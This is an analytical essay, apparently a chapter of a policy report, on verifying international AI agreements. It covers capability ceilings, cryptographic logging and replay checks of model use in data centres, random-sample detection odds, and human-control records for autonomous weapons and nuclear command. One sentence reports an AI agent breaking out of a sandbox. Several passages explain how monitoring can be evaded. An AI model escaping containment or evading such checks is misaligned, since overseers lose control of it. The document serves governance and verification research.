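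Some proposals avoid capability scores. AI Futures Project suggests that companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to check dates and decide which activities count as AI research, possibly with exceptions for testing, safety work and monitoring. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a minimum time between a laboratory's frontier releases, which would restrict the public's access to new models but not the laboratory's own use of them. *Keep the Future Human* includes a cap on training and a limit on running speed of $10^{20}$ FLOP a second, which is about 250,000 H100s at the $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second assumed earlier for each chip.

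Dates and chip counts are harder to manipulate than test results, but they are a poorer measure of danger, because a nine-month-old model may still be capable enough to attack a power grid.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

In late 2026 the two leading American laboratories argued in public about a limit of this general kind. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed perplexity as a shared measure. Developers would commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. If the logarithms are natural, that is a perplexity of about 2, compared with nearly 2.5 for GPT-4o.

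On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen if it were breached.

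The wording suggests that these limits would apply to training rather than release. Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets "a first limit on development". Release comes up separately, in a call for shared norms on evaluating new models "by the time they are first used". Earlier, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) also called for mandatory safety bars for "continued development", enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. On this wording, a laboratory that trained a model past the limit would breach it even without releasing the model. The limit would restrict release only indirectly, by preventing such models from being trained.

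The choice of loss as the metric fits that reading. Loss falls gradually during a pretraining run, so a developer can watch it and stop at the limit. But a ceiling on capability in service would have to measure what a product can do after months of further training, and loss is a poor guide to that.

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures, but argued that loss does not capture what reinforcement learning adds to a model. Kaplan also argued that a limit based on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's points, that laboratories could use the pause to find better training methods and come out of it with a stock of unused improvements. Larsen and colleagues share that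 worry but still think the limit would be worth having if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would buy time and could be amended.

Kaplan's main fear was recursive self-improvement without human oversight, the same feedback loop that worries Scher and colleagues. A limit on internal use might help prevent this, but a limit on public release would not. On the same day as Altman and Brockman's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on improving future models (quoted in Reece 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Of everything the two companies offered, this comes closest to a deployment agreement, because it lets Anthropic train the model but delays one use of it.

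Both companies also held back training. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Constantin reports that OpenAI had paused work on its strongest models in September, including tests, because an agent had broken out of a sandbox. The companies made these choices about their own work and could reverse them. But the choices suggest that developers who worry about losing control of a model restrict training first.

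### One model under two names

The effect of a capability ceiling depends heavily on exactly what it measures, as Anthropic's current top models show. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Mythos lacks those safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for it (Gangwar, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026).

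A perplexity limit would allow both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 or ban both, because they come from the same pretrained model. A hacking test could separate them if the testers used each product as customers get it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how the safeguards on the first version of Fable, launched in June, sent requests on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A hacking test of that version would therefore have partly measured Opus. Fable might then fall under the ceiling while Mythos exceeded it, even though the two should score about the same on an ordinary programming test, where the safeguards seldom step in.

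The ceiling article above requires testers to switch the safeguards off. If the shared model then scored above *C*, both products would have to leave the market, and even hospitals and software firms that had never asked about a pathogen would lose Fable. The ban on named services would be much less restrictive. Fable could stay as long as its safeguards held, and so could Mythos, provided Anthropic's government declared the exempt organisations and their work stayed defensive.

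A ceiling that covered internal use would restrict more of Anthropic's work than a market ban would. The company says that during prerelease testing the 5.2 models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A migration that the company actually needed counts as deployment, even if Anthropic calls it testing. Anthropic would have to stop using any model above the ceiling for such work.

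The company would keep the weights in every case, and could continue testing the model, fine-tune it and train a successor. The gap between its best stored model and its best legal product could widen with each generation. Gangwar notes that government directives have already led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic has since released newer versions of both.

If Mythos were illegal but Fable were not, Anthropic's data centres would still be running Mythos's weights, because Fable uses the same weights with safeguards. Anthropic could break the rule by switching off the safeguards for one more account. This would require no new training or extra chips, and nothing would look different from outside the data centre.

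## Checking how models are used in data centres

To enforce a capability ceiling or a ban on particular services, a rival needs evidence from inside a data centre about which model produced an output, which safeguards were on and, for some rules, what the output was for. The operator will not want to hand over its model or its customers' conversations. Most proposals try to solve this with delayed, random checks. The operator locks in a record of everything its chips did without revealing it, and the verifier later demands to see small, randomly chosen parts of it.

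Baker and colleagues split verification into checking that declared computing is what the operator says it is and ruling out undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. Recent technical progress has mostly been on checking declared computing.

### From a declared plan to a reviewed exchange

Before a model serves anyone, its operator files an *inference plan*. The plan identifies the model and the hardware it will run on, and sets out which users it may serve, which topics it may cover and how much computing it may use per request. If a treaty requires only that registered data centres run approved models, the plan may need only a model identifier and a list of chips. A plan for Fable would also have to describe the safeguards that distinguish it from Mythos.

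The operator identifies the model by its *fingerprint*, a short string of characters made by passing the weights through a hash function. Changing even one weight produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the weights from the string. A testing body can therefore record the fingerprint of the model it examined, and a verifier can later check that the model in service has the same one.

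*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, describes a system for hashing the operator's traffic. A customer's prompt reaches a group of servers over a cable fitted with a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic. The tap hashes everything that goes in or out, without distinguishing prompts from routine file transfers, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator an identical copy of that signal, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The operator keeps the readable text and a list of which hashes belong to which exchange.

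These hashes are *cryptographic commitments*. They reveal nothing about the text, but they prevent the operator from rewriting an exchange afterwards. Days or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the text behind them. The verifier must choose only after the operator has submitted the commitments, because an operator who knew the selection in advance could follow the rules for those exchanges and break them in the rest.

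The text then goes to a review facility that both sides trust. In Cankaya's design, the facility is inside the operator's data centre but has no connection to ordinary networks. It contains at least three small clusters from different suppliers, with one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the text against the hashes, reruns the model on the prompt and compares the result with the recorded answer. Software then screens the exchange for banned uses. Nothing leaves the facility unless the clusters agree, and even when they find a violation, they may release only the hashes of the suspicious records.

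Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a similar review in a neutral data centre overseen by both sides, and points out that the verifier also has secrets. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and an operator who has seen the test can train a model to pass it. Harack reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already demonstrated this kind of mutual privacy by running jointly inspected code on private data from several organisations. Those organisations were cooperating, but a treaty system would have to work between governments that expect each other to cheat.

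Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway that hashes all the traffic crossing a data centre's boundary without requiring either side to trust a chip supplied by the other. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but nobody has yet tested the full design in hardware. The design also relies on guards and inspections to ensure that the data centre has no other link to the outside, and it doesn't cover computers elsewhere.

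### Rerunning the model

The review works only if the model gives the same answer when the verifier runs it again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but the operator can record the random seed, the number that determines those choices. Rounding is harder to deal with. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and the order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip is processing together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model received the same input 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and produced 80 different outputs. An operator caught cheating could blame the mismatch on rounding.

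Karvonen and colleagues measure how much a model's answers vary when the operator is honest. When the operator and verifier used the same seed, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. If the operator secretly substituted a cheaper model compressed to four bits per weight, the method could detect it almost perfectly from 300 tokens.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that most of the variation is not random. Repeated runs were identical to the last bit when the type of chip, weights, software, division of work between chips and number of requests processed together were the same. The exceptions came from a few pieces of software that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors, so a verifier might not need the operator's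 hardware. The program has worked on a small model with a simpler design than most frontier models, and Cankaya expects the method to extend to those.

Companies have their own reasons to want such checks. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that rechecks a model's outputs, mainly to limit the theft of weights, and notes that the same checks would expose software faults.

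The main alternatives to rerunning the model are either too slow or too dependent on the chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model. But Karvonen and colleagues report that one system took 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 41 days.

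Confidential computing is much faster. The chip runs code in a sealed area and signs a statement of what it ran, but the signature is only as trustworthy as the chip. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) says cloud companies could adapt the technology to attest inference within two or three years, but Ansari's companion study, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), says using it for governance on AI chips still needs research and development. Harack thinks today's version is probably good enough for commercial models but would not count on it to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China.

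### What random checks catch

Suppose the verifier reviews a randomly chosen fraction $f$ of all exchanges, and $k$ exchanges break the rule. The chance that a given violation escapes review is $1-f$, so the chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^k.$$

| Exchanges that break the rule | 0.1% reviewed | 1% reviewed | 10% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
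| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A verifier that reviews 0.1 per cent of traffic will almost certainly catch a state that breaks the rule 5,000 times, but will almost certainly miss one that breaks it ten times. A state is more likely than not to escape detection if it commits fewer than about 700 violations. The verifier would have to review about 26 per cent of all traffic to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten violations.

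The same mathematics looks more encouraging in Cankaya's paper on exact replay. If an operator misreports 0.1 per cent of its records, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record, however large the total. Checking an answer is also often three to five times faster than generating it, because a verifier who already has the whole answer can feed it through the model at once instead of producing it token by token. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 typical exchanges would take about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind a day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

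But misreporting 0.1 per cent of exchanges on a large service would still produce many false records. OpenRouter handles about two trillion tokens a day, or roughly 330 million exchanges if each averages 6,000 tokens, so 0.1 per cent would be 330,000 false records a day. If only ten of a day's exchanges were forbidden, the same 3,200 samples would have about a one in 10,000 chance of including any of them.

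A violator's risk of being caught depends on how many exchanges the forbidden project takes. An agent trying to break into a power company might call its model thousands of times, whereas a scientist with a few questions about a pathogen might need only a dozen exchanges. Many of the agent's calls will look like ordinary programming, which makes it harder to catch. If reviewers check 0.1 per cent of exchanges and recognise every violation they see, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 violations. If they recognise only half of those they see, the chance falls to 39 per cent.

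Reviewers will also flag innocent exchanges. If they reviewed 330,000 exchanges a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, they would raise 33 false alarms a day. Cankaya warns in a system overview that an agreement could collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as cheating, but that deterrence would weaken if operators could always blame a fault. The parties would need to agree in advance on how to investigate an alarm and how much more the operator must disclose at each step.

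A delay before review weakens the check further. An operator may insist on one because recent records could reveal a military operation or an unreleased product, and the delay adds to $t_d$, the time to detection in the test of adequate verification. Storing the records lets the verifier recheck old exchanges with better screening software, so a violator can never be sure of having escaped detection. That may deter a government that fears later exposure, but it won't stop a cyberattack that ends before the records are reviewed.

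None of these checks covers computers outside the scheme, where $f$ is zero. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fits in the memory of about 25 H100s, or 13 if its owner compresses it to one byte per weight. Even MIRI's strict draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. That is enough to run the compressed model for a weapons laboratory, though not for a whole country.

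Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider monitoring inference difficult because the verifier has to know about every copy of the model in use. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and then watching that data centre closely. This makes sense as a defence against theft, but under a treaty the suspected violator may be the model's owner, who could have copied the weights on the day training finished. To rule that out, inspectors would have to monitor at least the end of training, even if the agreement only restricted use.

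### Whether use is easier to check than training

Models are generally harder to observe in use than in training, though deployment agreements are attractive partly because the opposite seems true.

The hardest problem is that whether a use is harmful can depend on context that the transcript doesn't show. An attack on hospital software and an audit of it can produce identical transcripts, so a reviewer would need other information to tell them apart. A rule on training can usually avoid this problem, because a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP exceeds a cap of $10^{25}$ FLOP whatever its owner intends to do with the model.

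Records of use are also more sensitive than training records. Training records can expose a company's methods, but prompts can expose patients' illnesses, a bank's plans or the targets a defence ministry is considering. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. Hashing and sealed review reduce the exposure, but a government would still have to believe that they work before giving a rival's equipment any access to its ministries' prompts.

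A small amount of use can do serious harm and, by the sampling arithmetic, easily escape detection. Training a model with $10^{26}$ FLOP would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, if each chip performed the $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second assumed earlier. Running one copy of the model might take 25 H100s. A regime that looked for large clusters would have a reasonable chance of finding the training run but almost no chance of finding the single copy.

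Another objection used to be that the checking methods were too slow, and zero-knowledge proofs still are for large models. Work on replay has largely answered this objection for checking whether the declared model produced the recorded answer. It helps much less in checking whether the answer served a banned purpose.

Cankaya's system overview treats using an approved model for a banned purpose as the hardest violation to detect. Cankaya argues that a system that could detect this could also detect an unapproved model or a secret training run. The reverse isn't true, because a detector can recognise training without interpreting what a model writes.

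Such a detector may need to measure only a chip's supply current. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip idled, ran a model or trained one. A program that had learned only from recordings of permitted work then monitored the chip for a day. The operator alternated short bursts of training with normal inference, and the program detected all 188 bursts that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

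That result is impressive for a sensor that reads no prompts, but the experiment used one chip running a very small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. The method also depends on honest recordings of permitted work. If the operator trains a model while the verifier is making those recordings, the monitor can learn to ignore training, without any sign that it has failed. Earlier detectors that learned from examples of both training and inference also did well, but Kimpson notes that one caught only 43 per cent of training disguised in a way its examples didn't include.

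There is still a good case for checking large-scale use. If a state ran a million copies of a model as researchers, each producing 50 tokens a second, it would need 25,000 chips, nearly as many as the training run above. This assumes 2,000 tokens a second per chip, the rate that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues assume for a large cluster. The chips would be occupied for as long as the work lasted, so inspectors would have a new chance to detect it every day, which they don't have with a training run that has already finished.

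Inference also has technical advantages for inspectors. Cankaya's system overview suggests that they could monitor inference by putting taps around groups of a few hundred chips. For training, they might have to enclose the entire cluster or tap the much faster links between its machines. Inference is also easier to replay exactly, because training uses more operations that can add numbers in a different order on each run, unless the developer chooses software that avoids them.

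Commercial providers already collect much of the data needed to check how models are used. They count the tokens in each request, identify the account that sent it and keep logs to look for abuse. Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern inference, and 15 of them rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses. But the most worrying potential violator of a treaty is a highly capable state that deploys the model itself, and it would keep its own logs. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against such a state.

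A verifier would have a fair chance of catching a state that used a banned model on a huge scale in declared data centres, but a poor chance if the state used it only for a few important tasks. Checking use is therefore a reasonable complement to checking training for capability ceilings. For bans on particular services, the verifier would probably depend more on victims, defectors and intelligence agencies than on random samples.

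### Watching development and leaving inference freer

If training is generally easier to check than deployment, states could instead monitor development closely and let each other run finished models with much less scrutiny.

One design would confine major training to large data centres in known locations. Inference could also take place in small data centres built into shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container's hardware in a controlled facility and then seal the container. The owner could then move it anywhere, including to a military base, while sensors reported whether anyone had opened it. The verifier would know that the chips inside were not doing forbidden work without learning their location.

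Scher and Thiergart describe a limit on data transfer that would suit such containers. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The link could carry prompts and answers, but not the far larger flow of data needed to train a model across several sites. A verifier could enforce this without knowing much about what the chips were computing.

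Armed forces might accept this more readily than limits on use. States have usually been more willing to restrict what they build in peacetime than to let a rival check how they use their weapons. The arrangement might also make a crisis less dangerous. If one state abandoned the agreement and began a forbidden training run, others could threaten its known development sites. But they couldn't expect to destroy its hidden containers in a surprise attack, so they would have less reason to launch one.

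The containers are speculative. Signals from the sensors might reveal a container's location, and AI chips fail often enough that owners would repeatedly have to bring containers back for repair and another inspection.

A more basic weakness is the assumption that inference, unlike development, does not shift the balance of power. According to Ansari, a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP that can make repeated attempts or reason for longer might manage a task that would require a model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP to answer in one pass. A state could then gain some of the advantage of a forbidden training run by buying more containers.

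Containers could also run models that design better training methods. Their owner would still have to use a monitored site to train a large successor with those methods, and inspectors there would have a chance to stop the training. Inspectors would not have that chance with a cyberattack by an existing model, because the attack needs no further training. This design would not forbid such an attack either.

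## Limits on AI in weapons and nuclear command

Armed forces run AI in drones, ships and command posts as well as in data centres. Inspectors would have far less access to these drones, ships and command posts than to data centres, and a mistake in one of them could start or widen a war. Limits on military integration restrict the authority that armed forces give AI, whatever models the state has trained. A treaty could ban AI from deciding on the use of nuclear weapons, ban weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, or ban the use of AI to attack an opponent's nuclear command systems.

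### What the limits would forbid

A nuclear command system consists of the sensors, communications and people through which a leader learns of an attack and orders a response. The narrowest rule would require only that a human make the final decision. AI could still interpret the satellite data, conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to decide whether to agree. The Pentagon set a wider rule for American forces in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because a leader who sees only a machine's conclusion has little basis for rejecting it.

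For weapons in general, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed a treaty that would require a human decision for every robotic attack. Gubrud and Altmann are physicists and members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a non-governmental group. Their treaty would ban states from developing, testing, stockpiling or using weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. The ban goes further than a deployment agreement, but most of the checks they propose apply to use.

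It is hard to say what counts as a human selecting a target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons relies on the same idea, and Gubrud and Altmann object that an operator might satisfy its definition by looking at a group of targets the machine found and just saying "Go". They suggest requiring one unmistakable action to select the target, if there is any ambiguity, and another to fire. The commander would also have to hold fire without enough information to tell combatants from civilians independently of the machine's assessment. Taken literally, this would rule out many strikes in which officers depend on software to pick targets out of video.

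They would make an exception for weapons that shoot down incoming missiles and shells faster than people can react. Such a weapon would have to protect a vehicle or place with people in it, operate under human supervision, and never attack people by itself.

Some armed forces would rather keep a weapon within operating limits than control each shot. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) told UN negotiators in 2019 that such a "box" may help a commander reduce the harm a weapon does, but does not make the weapon itself more predictable.

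A ban on AI attacks against nuclear command systems would cover acts such as disabling early-warning satellites or cutting the radio links to missile submarines. Drafters would have to decide whether the ban also covers breaking into a command network without disrupting it. Spies and saboteurs need much the same access, and a state that discovers an intruder in its launch network can't tell which it has found. Some satellites and radio links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a state that attacks them to win a conventional battle might appear to be preparing a nuclear first strike.

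### What states have accepted

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covered only that decision, and they did not define human control or set up a way to check it. China had already warned in a 2021 position paper, cited by Lonergan, that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and upset the global strategic balance. The loosely worded understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting may extend human control to other military decisions.

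The United States and China have announced no ban on attacking each other's nuclear command systems. A 1971 agreement, which is a distant precedent, required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems, but it did not forbid such interference.

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular arms, such as lasers meant to blind people. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014 and agreed on non-binding guidelines in 2019.

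Before the convention's November 2026 conference in Geneva, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting such negotiations. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but others, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed them, and the final text left open whether any future measures would be binding.

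More than 100 states already favoured a binding instrument in 2024, and Altmann (2024) counted ten opponents in *Verification Is Possible*. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty in 2028 as well. The supporters could negotiate their own treaty elsewhere, as other states did for landmines in 1997, but it would not bind the states whose armies are developing the most advanced of these weapons unless they chose to join.

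The UN General Assembly has also addressed military AI more broadly, starting with a resolution in December 2024, but its resolutions do not bind states. Mahmood (2026) points out in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary domestic commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026, does not regulate autonomous weapons.

States have probably lost the chance to ban autonomous weapons before anyone uses them. In 2024, Altmann thought states could still ban the weapons before coming to depend on them, although early models might already have been used in Libya and Ukraine. In 2026, GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, described autonomous weapons as deployed in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan. Activists cited by ABC News say only that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few cases, not yet on a wide scale.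 The two accounts may differ partly because they define "autonomous" differently.

### Inspecting a weapon

A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be the easiest to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and mounting points under the wings, all visible from outside. But Altmann reports that around 40 countries had armed drones by 2024, and he doubts that they will give them up soon. A more acceptable treaty would allow remotely controlled drones and forbid autonomous attacks. But the same aircraft can do both, and the only difference may be in its software.

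A state could try to prove that the AI in a weapon has no access to the trigger. Neutral inspectors would study the design to confirm that the computer running the model has no connection to the firing mechanism, then check that the actual weapons match the design. But almost any detail of a weapon's design can help an enemy defeat it. Engineers could also add a connection after the inspectors left, or have an automated system elsewhere send the command to fire.

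Such a remote system would still need a link to the weapon, which an enemy can often jam, so the rule would have some value even against a state that evaded it. Inspectors could also find a forbidden connection later by returning unannounced or examining the wreckage of a captured drone.

A state could also show that a weapon's hardware is too weak for full autonomy because it lacks the processing power, memory or electricity to run a capable enough model. This would also require disclosing secrets, and the limit would be hard to set. Recognising the outline of a tank and steering towards it takes far less computation than planning an attack across a city. A processor too weak for today's models may also be strong enough for a more efficient one in three years, with no change to the hardware inspectors approved.

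If the treaty allows some AI in weapons, inspectors could approve a particular model and then check that the weapon contains it. Testing the model in a secure facility is easier than checking the weapon, which would require inspectors to read the fingerprint of the model loaded on it, probably by handling the weapon at a neutral site. The owner would fear that inspectors might also copy the model, or that an enemy might recover it from wreckage.

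Engineers might solve that problem by encrypting the model with a key that exists only inside the weapon's chip. Inspectors would watch the model being loaded, record the fingerprint of the encrypted version, and check later that it had not changed. No known weapon has such a chip, and building one to a standard that rival armies would trust might take several years.

Even then, the owner could install a different model after the inspection. Altmann considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a remotely controlled weapon cannot attack autonomously, because its owner can quickly upload a modified program. Hardware that blocked every new model would prevent this, but it would also block legitimate updates. Armies fighting an enemy that keeps changing its jamming and camouflage need to update their software often, so they are unlikely to accept such hardware.

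The remaining option is to check how a weapon behaves in use. A chip could enforce simple rules, somewhat like civilian satellite-navigation receivers, which shut down above certain speeds and altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide missiles. But the checks would use computing power and might disable the weapon during a battle. The owner would also have the rules and could study how to get around them. Keeping records for later review interferes much less with the fighting.

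### Sealed records of human control

Gubrud and Altmann designed such a system of records. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) argues that inspectors could verify that an accountable person decided on each attack. The system doesn't attempt to prove that a weapon has no autonomous mode, which Gubrud concedes may be impractical.

Suppose an officer at a console orders a drone to fire at a truck. The console records the video and other data the officer saw, the commands given, and a view of the officer's hands on the controls. It also records codes for the officer and the responsible commander, which might come from physical keys needed to operate the weapon. The officer's own state keeps the whole record, $R$.

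A device called a glass box, whose hardware and software are open to both sides, seals the record with a cryptographic commitment of the kind proposed for data centres. It computes a hash of the record, $H(R)$, and stores it with the time of the command, $t_c$. Gubrud and Altmann call the pair a *use of force identifier*. A second glass box on the drone detects the shot, logs its time, $t_w$, and stores a hash of the drone's own data. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its identifier to the drone's glass box. This shows that the console and drone were in contact.

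Inspectors from an international treaty organisation would regularly collect the hashes. If somebody later alleged that the drone had acted by itself, the organisation would ask the state for the original record. Investigators would accept the record they received, $R'$, as evidence of a human order only if

$$H(R') = H(R) \quad \text{and} \quad t_c < t_w.$$

The first condition fails if anyone has altered the record since the attack. The second fails if the order came too late to have caused the shot, for example if the drone fired at 14:03:05 and the console logged the officer's order at 14:03:07.

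Altmann later suggested that states could transmit the hashes remotely through a secure channel, since few armies would want foreign inspectors visiting their control stations during a war. The organisation would request the original records once they no longer affected the fighting, usually within about a year. It would choose which attacks to check at random or in response to suspicions. Reasons for suspicion would include a drone reacting faster than a person could, or a swarm splitting into more groups than the available operators could control.

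The number of hashes could reveal how many drones a state was operating. States could avoid this by combining many hashes into one and sending it on a fixed schedule, so that outsiders couldn't tell a quiet day from a busy one.

The system looks affordable because, according to Altmann, armed forces already record remote attacks routinely and would mainly have to add the glass boxes and the software for the hashes. He disputes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's view that arms control of AI weapons is "currently technically unverifiable", and thinks the main problem is political will. iPRAW's *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), a four-page briefing on how states might check a future UN protocol, surveys challenges and possible solutions but does not propose a complete system. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme is more specific, which makes it easier to criticise.

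Its most obvious gap is that an order from a human is weak evidence of human judgment. An officer who approves a machine's proposal every ten seconds will produce 360 valid records an hour. Investigators who opened the records could see from the video how long the officer looked at each target, but the treaty would need a standard for how many seconds amount to control.

A state could also keep weapons outside the system. All remotely operated weapons would have to be registered and carry glass boxes, but an unregistered drone would leave no hash to check. Investigators would need to find its wreckage or connect the strike to the state in some other way. A state may also be able to cheat with registered weapons, for example by staging an operator's actions for the camera while software controls the drone. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically. Weapons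 that destroy themselves in the attack need different rules, since inspectors can't download anything from them afterwards. Altmann suggests that they send their data to the control station just before they strike.

The requirement for a working link is harder to keep to in wartime. An army gains most from autonomy when an enemy is jamming its drones, because an autonomous drone can finish its attack without a link. Under the scheme, a drone that lost its link would have to hold fire. An army losing drones to jamming every day would be under strong pressure to break the rule, whatever it had promised in peacetime.

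As with data centres, the delay before review keeps the scheme well short of adequate verification. Records opened six months after a three-week offensive could support prosecutions or sanctions, but the violator would already have benefited. Gubrud was more optimistic, arguing that the scheme and other monitoring should ensure that no state would risk a violation for "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". That description of the benefits was reasonable in 2014, but it does not fit an army that has already built its tactics around autonomous drones.

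Even after five years of serious technical work, rules on AI weapons would probably be only partly verifiable. That work could produce reliable glass boxes and perhaps chips that prove which model they contain, but it would do much less to persuade armies to let rivals examine their weapons or to settle how much human attention an attack requires.

### Rules that nobody can check

States keep some rules even though compliance can't be checked. Gubrud and Altmann mention the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, and on blinding lasers. These examples are encouraging, but an army gives up little by forgoing such weapons, since it can win without them. Autonomous drones, however, may decide battles, so a side that honors a ban could lose to one that secretly uses them. Each side therefore has a reason to cheat if it expects the other to.

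A ban on autonomous weapons could slow their development even if no one verified compliance. Powerful autonomous weapons need extensive trials under full autonomous control, and Gubrud and Altmann think states would struggle to hide such trials, especially once the trials were clearly illegal. This argument depends on the ban covering tests, and it is stronger for a new kind of swarm than for a small change to an existing drone.

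Nuclear launch decisions are different because each state has its own reason to keep them in human hands. Let $q$ be the yearly chance of a surprise nuclear attack and $G$ the benefit of automatic retaliation if one comes. Let $e$ be the yearly chance that an automatic system launches by mistake and $L$ the resulting loss. Giving the decision to a machine pays only if

$$qG > eL.$$

A mistaken launch against another nuclear power would probably bring retaliation, so $L$ could be the destruction of the country. Even if $e$ were only 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 30 years would be about 3 per cent. $G$ is much smaller, because retaliation cannot restore cities already destroyed.

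The best argument for automatic retaliation is that it might reduce $q$ by deterring the attack. But a rival has to know about the system to be deterred by it, so secretly breaking the 2024 pledge for this purpose would make little sense.

Governments do not always follow this logic. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could respond, so they built Perimeter, a system to ensure that a launch order could still get through, and kept it largely secret. According to people who worked on it, Perimeter left the last decision to officers in a bunker, and its planners had rejected a fully automatic version. A government with a small arsenal and only a few minutes' warning might be more tempted to automate the decision, but it would also be accepting a larger risk of destroying itself by mistake.

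The 2024 pledge can therefore be credible without inspections, because a rival's cheating wouldn't make it wiser for a state to automate its own launches. For the same reason, the pledge probably changes little. It may help officials resist proposals for more automation, and it gives both governments an agreed starting point for discussing warning systems, where the temptation to use AI is greater.

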